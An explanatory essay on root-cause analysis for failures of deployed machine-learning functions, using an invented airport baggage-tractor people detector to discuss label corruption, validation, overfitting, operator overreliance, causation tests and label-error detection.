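# Root causes of failure in deployed machine-learning systems: corrupted training data, validation errors, overfitting, operator overreliance and adversarial deception

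## How a machine-learning function is built, checked and used

A machine-learning function is a task inside a larger system, such as spotting people in front of a vehicle, that a model has learned to perform from data. Engineers collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its answers fit them, so no programmer writes rules for what a person looks like. These functions help steer cars, read medical scans and pick out targets for weapons, where a wrong answer can kill people.

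When such a function fails in use, an evaluator has to find out why. Nagy and Miller (2021), in *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety*, named five root causes that might deserve a closer look: corrupted training data, mistakes in validating the data, overfitting, an operator who relies on the system too much, and deception by an adversary. A root cause is a fault without which the failure would not have happened and whose removal would prevent similar ones. Bruce Nagy is an engineer at the Navy's weapons centre at China Lake, and Scot Miller is a researcher at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey. They wrote for the people who certify Navy weapons as safe. The five causes arise at different stages, from the first recording of data to the operator's use of the system.

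### From recordings to a working detector

In an invented example, an airport buys self-driving tractors to pull baggage carts between the terminal and the aircraft. Ramp workers cross the same ground on foot. A camera on the tractor's nose sends images to a people detector, and when it detects somebody in the tractor's path, a controller applies the brakes. A safety operator rides along with a stop button.

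The maker first drives tractors around the apron by hand and saves the camera images. Annotators then draw a box around every person in the images and mark it "person". This mark is the label, the answer the model learns from. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats these examples as the component's specification, in place of the written document an ordinary software component would have. So a missing box amounts to a wrong requirement. The specification is also incomplete, because nobody can photograph every combination of people, weather and vehicles. To decide how many images to collect, engineers can train the model on a small batch first, plot accuracy against the amount of data, and extend the curve to the accuracy they want.

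Training comes next. The model is a formula with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. For each image x the model gives an answer f(x), and a cost function L measures how far that answer lies from the label y. The training procedure changes the parameters, a little at a time, so as to lower the average cost over all n examples:

(1/n) × Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The images that go into this sum are the training set. If one image in a thousand shows a worker crouching behind a cart, such images carry about a thousandth of the weight, so getting them right barely improves the average. The National Academies note that statistical learning tends to gain accuracy on common cases by making more errors on rare ones. Engineers can counter this by giving dangerous scenes more weight.

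Bonnie Johnson, a systems engineer at the Naval Postgraduate School, shows the same cycle in her slides *Safety in AI-Enabled Warfare Decision Aids* (Johnson, 2022): load the data, preprocess it, train, and repeat until the best model emerges. Her diagram also has a second, easily overlooked preprocessing step after release, which live data pass through before reaching the model. If the tractor's onboard computer scales or crops its images differently from the laboratory computer, the detector will receive images unlike any it was trained on, even though the model hasn't changed.

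Before release, the maker has to measure how well the detector works. Its score on the training set is a poor guide because training fitted the model to those images. The maker therefore keeps back a test set of labelled images that are not used in training, and compares the detector's answers with the labels. The error rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of examples.

Suppose the test set holds 10,000 images, 2,000 of them with a worker in the tractor's path. The detector misses the worker in 40 and reports somebody who is not there in 80. The overall error rate is 120 in 10,000, or 1.2%. A ramp worker would care more about the misses, which are 40 in 2,000, or 2%. Now suppose that 100 of the 2,000 images come from rainy nights and that 15 of the 40 misses are among them. The detector then misses 15% of workers on rainy nights and about 1.3% in all other conditions.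 The overall error rate can hide these differences, which is a reason to measure error rates scenario by scenario, as the National Academies recommend. They also want a separate team to specify and collect the test data, so that the people who built the detector do not choose the data used to test it.

A detector of this sort usually gives a score, and the maker has to choose the threshold above which the tractor brakes. With a lower threshold, the detector misses fewer workers, but the tractor makes more unnecessary stops. After enough of these, an operator may start to override them, so the threshold can also affect how the operator uses the system.

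Once the tractor is in use, no annotator is on the apron to point out when the detector overlooks someone. The field error, the rate at which the function is wrong in actual use, stays unknown unless somebody records the images and labels them afterwards. The test result predicts the field error only to the extent that the apron resembles the test set. A different airport, winter weather or a new style of work clothing can cause distribution shift, a difference between the conditions the data came from and the conditions of use. To address this, the National Academies propose continually watching for unfamiliar situations, collecting examples of them, retraining the function and testing it again.

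### From a hazard to its causes

The importance of an error rate depends on the harm an error can cause. Nagy and Miller note that 90% success is good for a program that recommends work shoes, but not reassuring for one that must tell a missile launcher from a church steeple or a hospital tower. They also give a 10% likelihood that the algorithm would target a hospital or church, but the figure does not support this, because the errors also include launchers that the algorithm missed. A function is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people or cause severe damage, which is true of the people detector but not of the shoe program.

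Safety engineers had a procedure for such functions long before machine learning. In American defence work it is MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). A standards catalogue lists an amended text of September 2023, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), as current, and a Department of the Air Force (2026) supplement of 1 May 2026 still refers to MIL-STD-882E. The 2012 text defines a mishap as an event that causes unintended death, injury or damage, a hazard as a condition that could lead to a mishap, and a causal factor as a mechanism that triggers the hazard.

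For the tractor, the method works backwards from the harm. The mishap is that the tractor hits a ramp worker, and the hazard is a moving tractor on ground where people walk. Engineers often trace the causes with a fault tree, as *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management* (Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues, 2021) did for missile defence. The mishap stands at the top, and below it branch the hardware failures, software failures and human errors that could produce it. The tractor hits the worker only if it does not brake by itself and the operator also does not press the button in time. It fails to brake if the brakes are faulty, the controller does not act on the detector's output, or the detector fails to detect the worker. Because the detector is built by machine learning, the branch below a detection failure leads to data, training and tests rather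 than to a line of code, as it would in an ordinary fault tree.

Next, the engineers rate the risk by combining severity with probability. Under the standard, a hazard is catastrophic, the highest of four severity classes, if it could cause death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental harm, or losses of $10 million or more. Probability ranges from frequent to improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. Even an improbable catastrophic hazard carries at least medium risk unless someone eliminates it.

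Countermeasures have a fixed order of preference. The airport could eliminate the hazard by keeping walkers and tractors on separate ground. If that is impossible, it could cap the tractor's speed, then add devices that interrupt the accident, then add warning signals, and last rely on procedures and training. The people detector is one of the devices that interrupt the accident, so its failure removes a protection and brings the hazard back.

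Engineers know how often a valve sticks from records of thousands of failures. The Department of Defense acknowledges that no such history exists for a single software function, so it replaces the probability of failure with a measure of control, which covers how much authority the software has over dangerous hardware and whether anything else could intervene. Control and severity together determine how much analysis the function needs. Autonomous software linked to a catastrophic hazard requires the most demanding analysis, including analysis of the code itself.

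Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) point out in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* that the usual code reviews and coverage tests do not work on a trained model, and that trying every possible input would take too long even for small systems. The people detector can make errors even if its code is flawless, because the errors lie in its parameters, which were learned from the images. Nagy and Miller suggest putting a human into the function so that its criticality rating drops and no code check is required. The evaluator still lacks the line-by-line inspection that would find the fault in ordinary software, and has to work through a list of possible causes.

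### The list of 31 causes

The list comes from a presentation that Johnson gave in March 2021. Nagy and Miller printed it two months later, next to a table of how failures appear from outside the system. That table groups twelve failure modes into three categories. In one, the system gives faulty advice, with outcomes that are biased, skewed or uncertain. Another covers problems between operators and the system, where operators distrust it, trust it too much, ignore it, misread it or feed errors into it. In the last, an adversary attacks the system by taking it over, corrupting its output, jamming it or stealing from it.

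Behind the modes stand 31 root causes in eight groups. The right-hand column shows where the five belong.

| Group | Root causes | Among the five |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Biased; incomplete; corrupted; mislabelled; wrongly associated; short of rare cases; unrepresentative | Corrupted training data |
| Data validation | Poor collection; poor validation methods; wrong criteria; too little validation | Validation errors |
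| Algorithm | Underfitting; overfitting; wrong cost function; wrong type of model | Overfitting |
| Operating data | Uncertain or wrong; corrupted; of a type the system cannot handle | None |
| Operational complexity | Events too fast for the decision process; too many options, or no workable one | None |
| Operator trust | Lack of explanation; lack of confidence; overreliance; too little training or experience | Overreliance |
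| Operator-induced error | System loses "trust" in the operator; misuse; operator fails at their own part | None |
| Adversarial attack | Hacking; deception; false or corrupt data; seizure of control | Adversarial deception |

The categories are not clear-cut. Overreliance is listed both as a mode of failure and as a root cause. If "corrupted training data" means any wrong content, however it got there, it includes mislabelled and wrongly associated examples, and it overlaps with the last group when an adversary corrupted the data. The four entries under data validation concern only the data. Mistakes in checking the model or the finished system have no separate entry, though the term "validation error", taken broadly, includes them. They too can make a function look fitter for use than it is.

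The list comes from a single group of connected researchers, so its repetition in their works is not independent support for it. *Human-Machine Weapons Engagement Decisions* (Johnson, Miller and colleagues, 2021), the poster for the project behind the list, names Johnson and Miller as the project's leaders and Nagy as its sponsor. Cruz and colleagues, who reproduce both tables, were Johnson's students. They also credit her with the failure modes, which Nagy and Miller credit to a 2017 paper by J. Faria. Nagy and Miller call the entries examples and give no frequencies for them. They chose their five causes for one fictional case, two robots that deliver packages, and do not claim that these are the most common.

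The three empty rows matter to an evaluator because an investigator limited to the five causes would be tempted to file the failures in those rows under the nearest cause. Mud on the tractor's lens is a fault in the operating data, and retraining won't remove the mud. A tractor hemmed in between a fuel truck and a wing may have no safe path left, which is operational complexity. A safety operator who presses the accelerator instead of the stop button has made an error, but has not trusted the machine too much or too little.

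### What 465 combinations mean

The Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity, which certifies the Navy's weapons, tries to establish the likelihood and consequence of every possible outcome of every function. Nagy and Miller multiply the 31 causes by "at least 15" weapon functions, such as navigating, avoiding obstacles and identifying the target, to get 465 combinations to assess. One of these is mislabelled data in navigation. If someone enters the height of a turn point as 1,500 feet instead of 1,500 metres, the weapon will probably fly into the hillside.

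The total of 465 assessments is a rough estimate. The paper's table of weapon functions has 13 rows, which would give 403. The count also includes storage and transport by truck, which may not involve machine learning. A weapon that used machine learning only for navigation, avoidance and target recognition would need 93 assessments. But the full figure gives an idea of the labour, since 465 assessments at half a working day each would take one person about a year.

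The work continues after that year. New training data can change a function's behaviour anywhere, and Nagy and Miller want certifiers to re-examine every such update. They predict that certifiers will not keep pace once machine learning is common, and they advise against updating the training data of systems already in operation. To reduce the number of combinations, they propose a worksheet that lists, for each task, what the machine does and how a person can observe, predict and direct it, with an added column for suspected root causes. They say the worksheet does not completely solve the evaluator's problem.

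After an accident, the evaluator may already know which function failed. If a tractor has hit someone because its people detector was at fault, for example, the evaluator has 31 possible causes to consider for that function. Two causes can also act together, such as a gap in the images and an operator who has stopped looking up, and 31 causes make 465 possible pairs.

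## What counts as a root cause

An evaluator with a list of 31 possible causes needs a way to decide whether any of them caused a particular accident. If a baggage tractor hits a worker on a wet night, one person may blame the rain, another the people detector, and a third the safety operator, who was looking at her phone. All three may be right, since some accidents can happen only when several things go wrong at once. Evaluators therefore use separate words for the event, the defects that led to it and the circumstances that contributed to it.

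### Failures, faults and causes

A failure is an observed event in which the function, or the system around it, did not do what safety required. On the apron, the failure was that the detector did not report a worker crouching behind a cart. A failure mode is the form a failure takes, such as missing a person or reporting one who is not there. The same mode can have many explanations.

A fault is a defect in the data, the model, a test, an interface or a procedure that can produce a failure. If annotators drew no boxes around crouching workers, the missing boxes are a fault, even in months when nobody crouches in front of a tractor. A contributing factor is anything that helped cause the failure, whether or not it is a defect. Rain is a contributing factor if it made the worker harder to see, but it is not a fault because it is not a defect in the system. Only a fault can be a root cause,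 and only if the failure depended on it and removing it would prevent similar failures.

Nagy and Miller list overreliance as both a failure mode and a cause. An evaluator who filled in both of their tables would therefore report the operator's excessive trust in the tractor as the cause of itself. Their example of the mode is people who assume that the algorithm is always right and stop thinking critically about its results. That describes what the operator did, and the evaluator still has to find out why. The cause may have been something the airport can change, such as a screen that never shows the detector's uncertainty or a procedure that gives her paperwork to do during the ride.

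### The but-for test

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (Moore, 2024), British and American courts usually decide whether a defendant's act caused an injury by considering whether the injury would have happened without the act. If it would have, the act did not cause it. This is called the but-for test, and an evaluator can apply it to a fault. If the detector would have missed the worker even with all the boxes in place, the missing boxes did not cause the miss.

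The evaluator also has to say what would have replaced the fault, because different replacements can give different answers. Engineers could delete the images with missing boxes, or they could draw the boxes. Deleting the images stops the detector from learning that a crouching worker is background, but it also leaves the detector with no examples of crouching workers, so it may still miss the man. Drawing the boxes provides those examples.

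Even when a comparison is well defined, its outcome can be hard to prove. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a sailor falls off a tug and drowns after somebody has destroyed the life preserver. Perhaps nobody would have thrown it in time, or far enough. Similarly, the safety operator might not have recognised a dark shape behind a cart even if she had been looking.

The detector is easier to examine, because engineers can correct the labels, retrain it and run it on the recorded images. But training usually involves random choices, so a retrained detector may find the worker by luck. Suppose engineers train ten detectors on the original labels and nine miss the worker, then train ten on corrected labels and only one misses him. This suggests that the errors in the original labels raised the chance of a miss from roughly 10% to 90%, though it does not prove that they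 caused the miss on the apron. Courts sometimes accept a similar argument, in which the act need only have been necessary for the harm to be as likely as it was.

The but-for test fails when two faults are each enough to cause the same failure. Suppose the missing boxes caused the detector to miss crouching workers, and the tractor's onboard computer also crops off the bottom of every image, where the worker was. If engineers corrected only the labels, the worker would still be outside the picture. If they corrected only the cropping, the detector would still miss him. The test therefore gives the absurd result that neither fault caused the miss.

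The same problem arises in law when two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Courts treat each fire as a cause. One justification is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", under which a fault is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the failure. The missing boxes and the worker's posture belong to one such set, and the cropping and his position belong to another, so the missing boxes and the cropping are both causes. An evaluator therefore can't rule out a fault just because repairing it alone changes nothing. Preventing the failure may require repairing several faults together.

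The problem also arises when no fault is sufficient by itself. Suppose a tractor brakes only if at least two of its three cameras detect a worker, and all three miss him because of separate faults. If any one camera were repaired, only that camera would detect him, so the tractor still would not brake.

If the first fire has already destroyed the house when the second arrives, only the first is a cause. Likewise, if another tractor with the same detector had been following close behind on the apron, it would have hit the worker a moment later, but it would not have caused his injury. That finding can be enough for a court, but the evaluator should still have the second tractor repaired, because the evaluation is also meant to prevent the next accident.

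Suppose a worker is injured on a rainy night. The detector missed the worker because its training set had few images of workers in those conditions, and the operator had stopped looking up. If either fault had been absent, the worker would not have been hurt, so both are causes under the but-for test. But the test does not rank them. The maker can truthfully say that the accident would not have happened if the operator had been watching, and the operator can say that it would not have happened if the detector had recognized the worker.

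The test also counts far too many things as causes. Henry VIII's obesity was probably necessary for England's defeat of the Spanish Armada, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but few people would call it a cause. The worker might not have been on the apron at that hour if a flight had not been late. The second part of the definition of a root cause excludes such cases. Punctual flights might have spared this worker, but they would not stop tractors from hitting other workers.

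### One accident and a high accident rate

In *Safety III* (2020), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, discusses the philosopher John Stuart Mill's definition of a cause as the whole set of conditions that invariably produces the effect. The cause of a fire, for example, is fuel, oxygen and a source of ignition together. Leveson points out that by this definition drunk driving does not cause accidents, because many drunk drivers get home safely and sober drivers crash too. The definition also implies that smoking does not cause lung cancer, a position the Tobacco Institute defended for decades.

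The solution is to separate general causal claims from claims about single events. "Smoking causes lung cancer" compares how often smokers and other people get the disease, but showing that smoking caused a particular man's cancer may require other evidence.

The cause of a machine-learning system's high error rate may not be the cause of a single accident. Suppose an overfitted detector, one that follows its training images too closely, misses 40 of 2,000 workers in a test, and a better-fitted one trained on the same data misses 20. The second detector finds at least 20 of the workers the first one missed, so overfitting was a but-for cause of at least half the original misses. But the worker in a particular accident may be someone both detectors miss. If a detector trained on corrected labels finds him, the labeling errors explain his accident, although overfitting still explains much of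 the original detector's poor record.

An evaluator who confuses the cause of a particular failure with the cause of the overall error rate can choose the wrong repair. If crouching workers are mislabeled in the training data and the model also overfits, reducing the overfitting may halve the error rate but leave crouching workers in as much danger as before. Correcting the labels addresses that danger, though it may hardly change the overall rate if few workers crouch.

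### Root cause and escape point

Three of the five causes that Nagy and Miller singled out can make the detector give a wrong answer. The other two let a fault or a wrong answer get past a check.

| Cause | Its job in the accident | What would have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted training data | Produces a wrong output | The detector reports the worker |
| Overfitting | Produces a wrong output | The detector reports the worker |
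| Adversarial deception | Produces a wrong output | The detector reports the worker |
| Validation error | Lets a fault into service | The maker finds the fault before release |
| Overreliance | Lets a wrong output become harm | The operator stops the tractor |

Validation errors and operator overreliance allow other faults to go unnoticed. A detector that misses workers after a bad test would have missed the same workers without any test, and an operator who never looks up is harmless as long as the detector makes no mistakes. An accident report that names only a validation error or overreliance is therefore incomplete, because it leaves out the fault that the test or the operator failed to catch.

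They are still causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the comparable case of someone who stops a lifeguard from saving a swimmer. Courts often treat that person as a cause of the drowning. A lifeguard who fails to act is usually liable only if he had a duty to act, and a safety operator with a stop button has such a duty.

Quality engineers distinguish the root cause of a problem from its escape point, which is the earliest check after the root cause that should have detected the problem but did not. The 8D method, an eight-step procedure for solving recurring problems that Ford first published in 1987, requires a team to find and correct both. Ford added the escape point to the method in the late 1990s.

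In the apron example, the root cause might be the boxes missing from the training labels. Suppose the same annotators also left out the boxes around crouching workers in the test images. Every time the detector missed a crouching worker in the test, its answer matched the label and counted as correct. The test is then the escape point, unless the maker had somebody review the labels beforehand, in which case the escape point is the review, because it came earlier. The operator is the last check, so she is seldom the earliest one that should have worked. She might be if an intruder taped a pattern to a cart to hide workers from the camera and no reasonable test before release would have included that trick.

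Quality-One, a consultancy, describes a stricter standard for root causes in 8D (eight disciplines) problem solving, which requires that people be able to turn the cause on and off at will. If a detector misses objects because its training data lacks some bounding boxes, engineers can add the boxes and retrain it to eliminate the misses, then remove the boxes and retrain it to bring them back. But if two faults are each enough to cause a failure, removing only one has no visible effect. The standard also suits data and software better than people, because nobody can turn an operator's trust on and off at will.

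### The argument against root causes

Some safety researchers reject the search for a root cause altogether. The best-known argument comes from Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short treatise from around 2000. Richard Cook was a doctor at the University of Chicago, but he applied the argument to transport and power generation as well as hospitals. It runs as follows:

1. Dangerous systems have many layers of defence, such as backup equipment, training and certification, and these usually work.
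2. A catastrophe therefore takes several small failures at once. Each is necessary, and only the combination is sufficient.
3. Such systems always contain flaws, and the mixture keeps changing. People regard the flaws as minor because no single one is enough to cause an accident.
4. Anyone who knows how the accident ended will think that the warning signs were more obvious than they were.
5. So there is no isolated cause, and people who name one are meeting a social need to blame something specific.
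6. Repairs aimed at the named cause do little good, because that exact combination was very unlikely to come back. The repairs also make the system more complex and may add new flaws.

The premises rule out a single root cause but allow several. If each small failure was necessary, each passes the but-for test and is a cause that somebody could repair. Cook's premise that one failure is never enough holds only while the defences are in place. If the airport takes the operator off the tractor to save money, a single fault in the detector may be enough to injure a worker.

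His claim about repairs fits trained models badly. If an airport runs 50 tractors with the same detector, all 50 have the same fault until somebody changes the model, and the same kind of accident can happen wherever a worker crouches in front of one. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* also criticise the search for a root cause, but for nearly the opposite reason. They warn that people who assume there is one will fix symptoms and have "the same accident over and over".

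Software engineers have also taken up Cook's argument. An essay on computer infrastructure failures, *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012), gives two reasons why a single cause is appealing. The engineers who built or ran the failed part are uncomfortable talking about mistakes and want the investigation to end. A complicated failure is also hard to keep in mind, so people settle for a simple story.

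Dekker (2017) writes that an investigator can treat human error as the cause of an accident, which ends the investigation, or as a symptom of deeper trouble, which begins it. He warns that investigators may give the error another label, such as "loss of situation awareness" or "procedural violation". Overreliance can easily become another such label. If the evaluator stops there, the airport will probably tell operators to pay more attention and leave the screen and the paperwork as they are.

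Leveson goes further and denies that root causes exist. Her alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a loss of control. Every controller, human or automatic, acts on an internal picture of the system, which feedback keeps up to date. If that picture is wrong, an accident can happen even though no part has broken. The tractor's operator may believe that the detector detects everyone, and she gets no feedback to correct her, because the detector gives no signal when it misses someone.

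The main example in Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) is a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after replacing its catalyst, and they warmed it with ethylbenzene. The two substances reacted, which everyone had believed impossible, and the pressure rose. An automatic system then closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, but this also trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded. According to Leveson, every protective device worked as designed. The operators had added heat because they thought the reactor was warming too slowly, and nobody had trained them for a restart or given them the rate of temperature increase. Scientists had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition had changed since then and nobody had tested it again.

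The case is good evidence that looking for broken parts is not enough, but weaker evidence against the idea of root causes, because a fault can also lie in a design or a procedure. An outlet that traps gas is a design fault, and the missing test is a procedural fault. The changed catalyst had also led to similar incidents, without explosions, at other Shell plants, which suggests that such faults are worth finding and repairing. Leveson acknowledges that there have been very few scientific comparisons of whether STAMP finds more of them than older methods do.

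### Where to stop

An investigator has to stop asking why at some point, and the people who run the system need something to repair. In *Addressing the Problems of Root Cause Analysis*, Embrey and Henderson (2004) say the method is meant to identify the underlying causes of accidents and recommend ways to prevent a recurrence. They surveyed British industry and found that few companies dealt with underlying causes systematically. This suggests that many investigations stop too early, which is also much of Dekker's and Leveson's criticism.

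Under Rolls-Royce's problem-solving guidance (2020), an investigation is finished when the investigators can prove the causes, have shown that the repair lasts, and have applied it to all similar products and processes that need it. For the tractor, the last condition means repairing every vehicle that uses the same detector and every other product trained on the same labels.

The rule does not settle how far back the evaluator should go, which depends on how broadly "similar failures" is interpreted. Suppose that the annotators drew no boxes around crouching workers because their written instructions mentioned only people who were standing or walking. Correcting the labels would repair this detector, and correcting the instructions would also protect the next one. If nobody at the company checks such instructions, a review procedure could prevent other gaps, such as the omission of workers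 lying under a vehicle. Leveson expects changes to management and procedures to bring the broadest benefit, because weaknesses there contribute to many different accidents.

Investigators can reasonably stop tracing causes when another step back would not lead to a repair that anyone can make. But the stopping point depends on who is investigating. The maker may stop at the detector because it cannot change the airport's staffing, and the airport may stop at the operator because it cannot retrain the detector. An evaluator who can demand changes from both has reason to go further back than either would.

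## Corrupted training data

Training data is corrupted when it contains wrong content, whether by accident or by design. For example, a photograph of a ramp worker labeled "cargo" is corrupt. A photograph with no bounding box around the worker is usually corrupt too, because it trains the detector to treat him as background.

A detector trained on accurate data can still be dangerous if the data are incomplete. If the maker photographed the apron only in summer, every label may be right, but the detector has no examples of workers in winter hoods. The maker can fix this by collecting more data. Corrupted data need correcting, and collecting more may not help, because annotators who overlook crouching workers in the first 10,000 images will probably overlook them in the next 10,000.

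Faults in the data a system reads in use, such as those caused by mud on the lens, are distinct from corrupted training data, but engineers may still want muddy images in the training set. Nagy (2021), in *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior*, argues that training data should include the noise of real operation, such as link failures, sensor malfunctions and typing errors, so that the model learns to work despite them. A muddy image with an accurate box around the worker is therefore a good training example. Nagy also wants evaluators to measure the training data directly, because testing a model's output reveals little about its contents.

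### Accidental corruption

Annotators introduce some label errors when they misclick, get tired, or disagree about whether a mechanic's legs under a fuselage count as a person. Software introduces others later by corrupting labels that were correct.

Before training, a program has to match each label to its image, which programmers call a join. If it matches them by time and the camera's clock is two seconds out, every box lands on an image from the wrong moment. A tractor at 15 km/h covers about 8 metres in two seconds, so a box meant for a worker may surround empty tarmac while the worker stands unmarked beside it. If the program matches by number instead and two tractors both number their images from 1, it may attach one tractor's labels to the other's images. Inspecting the label file or the image folder alone will not reveal these errors.

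Filters meant to clean data can also corrupt it. Annotators sometimes leave tiny bounding boxes behind by mistake, so a programmer may remove every box less than 25 pixels high, including correct boxes around distant workers. If the program deletes the whole image, the training set loses examples of distant workers. If it deletes only the box, the worker remains in the image without a label, and the detector learns to treat distant workers as background.

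A number in the wrong units can look reasonable. In Nagy and Miller's turn-point example, writing 1,500 feet for 1,500 metres puts the ground about 1,040 metres too low. A check for impossible values would miss the error, because many hills are 1,500 feet high, but a comparison with a second map would catch it. Whether the example counts as training-data corruption depends on where the number is stored. If the weapon looks up the height in flight, the number is part of its operating data, and retraining would not change it.

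Nagy and Miller also describe a ship's crew that has to load new training data into a weapon at sea. The connection drops several times, but the crew believes that the download worked. Normally the crew could compare checksums, short numbers computed from a file's contents that almost certainly differ if any part of the file has changed, but somebody has misplaced them. Nagy and Miller conclude that there is no way to check the data. That seems too pessimistic, since the shore base could compute the checksum again and send it, though somebody would first have to suspect a problem. A file of finished parameters could be corrupted in the same way. The training data ashore would then be sound, and only the ship's copy of the model would malfunction.

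Hardware is a less obvious source of errors. A defective processor may occasionally return a wrong result without raising an alarm, which engineers call a silent error. Training a large model takes so many calculations on so many chips that even a rare defect has many chances to appear. Later training steps may correct much of the damage, because each step changes the parameters only slightly. But machines that train a model together exchange results, so one bad value can also spread. Such errors corrupt the training calculation rather than the data. But if the same processor scales or crops the images beforehand, it can write wrong values into the stored data, which will remain when engineers retrain on healthy machines.

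Faults like these often come to light long after they would have been easy to fix. If the annotation instructions written in March omit crouching workers, the engineers may train and test the detector in July, and the first tractor may not encounter a crouching worker until October. By then another team may have used the same labels for a baggage loader, and someone may have adjusted the braking threshold to suit the faulty detector. Researchers call this a data cascade, in which an early fault in the data causes problems at successive later stages. The people who see the failure on the apron seldom wrote the instructions, and they will probably suspect the model first.

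### Random and systematic label errors

The harm that wrong labels do depends on whether they follow a pattern. The random case is easy to calculate. Take a test with two possible labels, "worker" and "no worker", in which each label has flipped to the other with probability r, whatever the image shows. If a is the detector's true accuracy, its answer agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured accuracy is

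a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r

If the true accuracy a is 99% and r is 5%, the measured accuracy m is 94.1%. Even a perfect detector would score only about 95%. An engineer who knows r can recover the true accuracy as (m − r)/(1 − 2r). As long as r is below 50%, the more accurate of two detectors still scores higher, but the gap between them shrinks. At r = 5%, a difference of one percentage point becomes 0.9 points.

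The distortion is much worse for the rate of missed workers. In the earlier test of 10,000 images, 2,000 showed a worker. The detector missed 40 of them and reported a worker in 80 images that had none. If 5% of the labels flip, 400 of the 8,000 images without a worker are labeled "worker". The detector correctly reports nobody in about 396 of these, but each now counts as a miss. Adding the 38 real misses that are still labeled "worker" gives 434 misses among the 2,300 images with that label, a rate of 19% instead of the true 2%.

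Random errors do less damage in training than systematic ones. If 5% of the images of standing workers have the wrong label, a model that fits the general pattern will usually still learn to report workers, because the other 95% are labelled correctly. The errors waste data, and a model that memorises individual examples may learn some of them. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, note that some earlier researchers had concluded that label errors were not a major concern, partly because deep learning seemed naturally robust to them. But when Northcutt's team had people check suspicious labels in ten well-known datasets, most of the errors were systematic.

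Systematic labeling errors leave no correct majority to learn from. If annotators mistake workers in rain ponchos for covered baggage and label them "cargo", the detector learns to make the same mistake from nearly every poncho in the training set. If the same annotators label the test images, the test counts these mistakes as correct. Suppose the test images show 2,000 workers, 100 of them in ponchos, and the detector misses all 100 along with 20 of the others. The measured miss rate would be about 1.1% (20 of 1,900), because the workers in ponchos aren't labeled as workers, while the true rate would be 6% (120 of 2,000). A better detector that found the workers in ponchos would score worse, because the test would count those 100 correct detections as false alarms.

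Northcutt and colleagues found a milder version of this effect in real image classifiers. On test images with wrong labels, larger models agreed with the wrong label more often than smaller ones did and gave the right answer less often, probably because larger models are better at learning patterns, including the annotators' habits. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on the full test sets, but it would have if somewhat more of the images had been mislabelled. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the small model ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 once the share of mislabelled test images rose by 6%.

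### How engineers find wrong labels

Checking every label by hand is expensive, so engineers usually start with the labels that a trained model contradicts. One way to do this is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang set out in *Confident Learning* (2019). It works as follows:

1. Divide the data into, say, five parts. Train a model on four of them and use it to predict the labels of the fifth. Repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. For an example x and a possible label j, the prediction is a probability p(j; x).
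2. For each label j, average p(j; x) over all the examples that carry that label. The average is the threshold tⱼ.
3. If an example carries the label i but its probability for a different label j reaches tⱼ, count it as an i that should probably be a j. If several labels reach their thresholds, choose the most probable.
4. Arrange the counts in a table of given labels against probable true labels, and scale it to the size of the dataset. This gives an estimate of how many labels of each kind are wrong. Then delete the suspects or have somebody check them.

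The thresholds account for models being more confident about some labels than others. Suppose images labeled "worker" receive an average probability of 0.9 for "worker". An image labeled "cargo" becomes a suspect if its probability for "worker" is 0.93 but not if it is 0.8, even though "worker" is its most probable label in both cases.

Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. The ponchos violate this assumption because annotators mistook workers for cargo more often when the workers wore them. A harder problem is that the models in the first step train on the same annotators' labels, so they will confidently predict "cargo" for a worker in a poncho, and the method will not flag the wrong label. Confident learning should therefore be better at finding labels that depart from the annotators' usual practice than at finding errors they make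 consistently.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used confident learning to find suspect labels in ten test sets of images, text and sound. Five people judged each suspect label, which counted as wrong if fewer than three of them agreed with it. On average, they confirmed 51% of the suspects as errors, and 3.3% of all labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to 10% in a set of quick sketches. These are minimum figures because nobody checked the labels that the method had passed. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors confident learning found in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, did not match well with those that people recognised.

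Most of those labels apply to a whole image or text, but a people detector needs a box around each person. Two recent audits of driving data are more relevant to such detectors. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) had people search again for pedestrians in 1,497 images from KITTI, a widely used driving dataset. Other annotators then answered simple questions about each box, such as whether it contained a real human and what the person was doing. Each box received an average of 48 answers.

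The original labels for these images included 896 pedestrians. Under strict rules, the team found 97 more with no box, as well as 109 badly placed boxes, and put the combined error rate at 18%. The rules counted only pedestrians at least 25 pixels high on whom the annotators largely agreed, and excluded areas that KITTI marks as "don't care", where labels are not meant to be complete. Without these restrictions, the rate rose to 49%. The missing boxes are more worrying, since a badly placed box still gives the model a sign that somebody is nearby.

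*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026) extended the work to more kinds of objects and three more datasets: Cityscapes, which also contains street scenes, and COCO and Pascal VOC, which contain everyday scenes. The loose rule counts every object with a probability of at least 50%, based on the annotators' answers. The strict rule requires a probability of at least 80% and a height of at least 40 pixels. All figures are percentages of the original number of labels.

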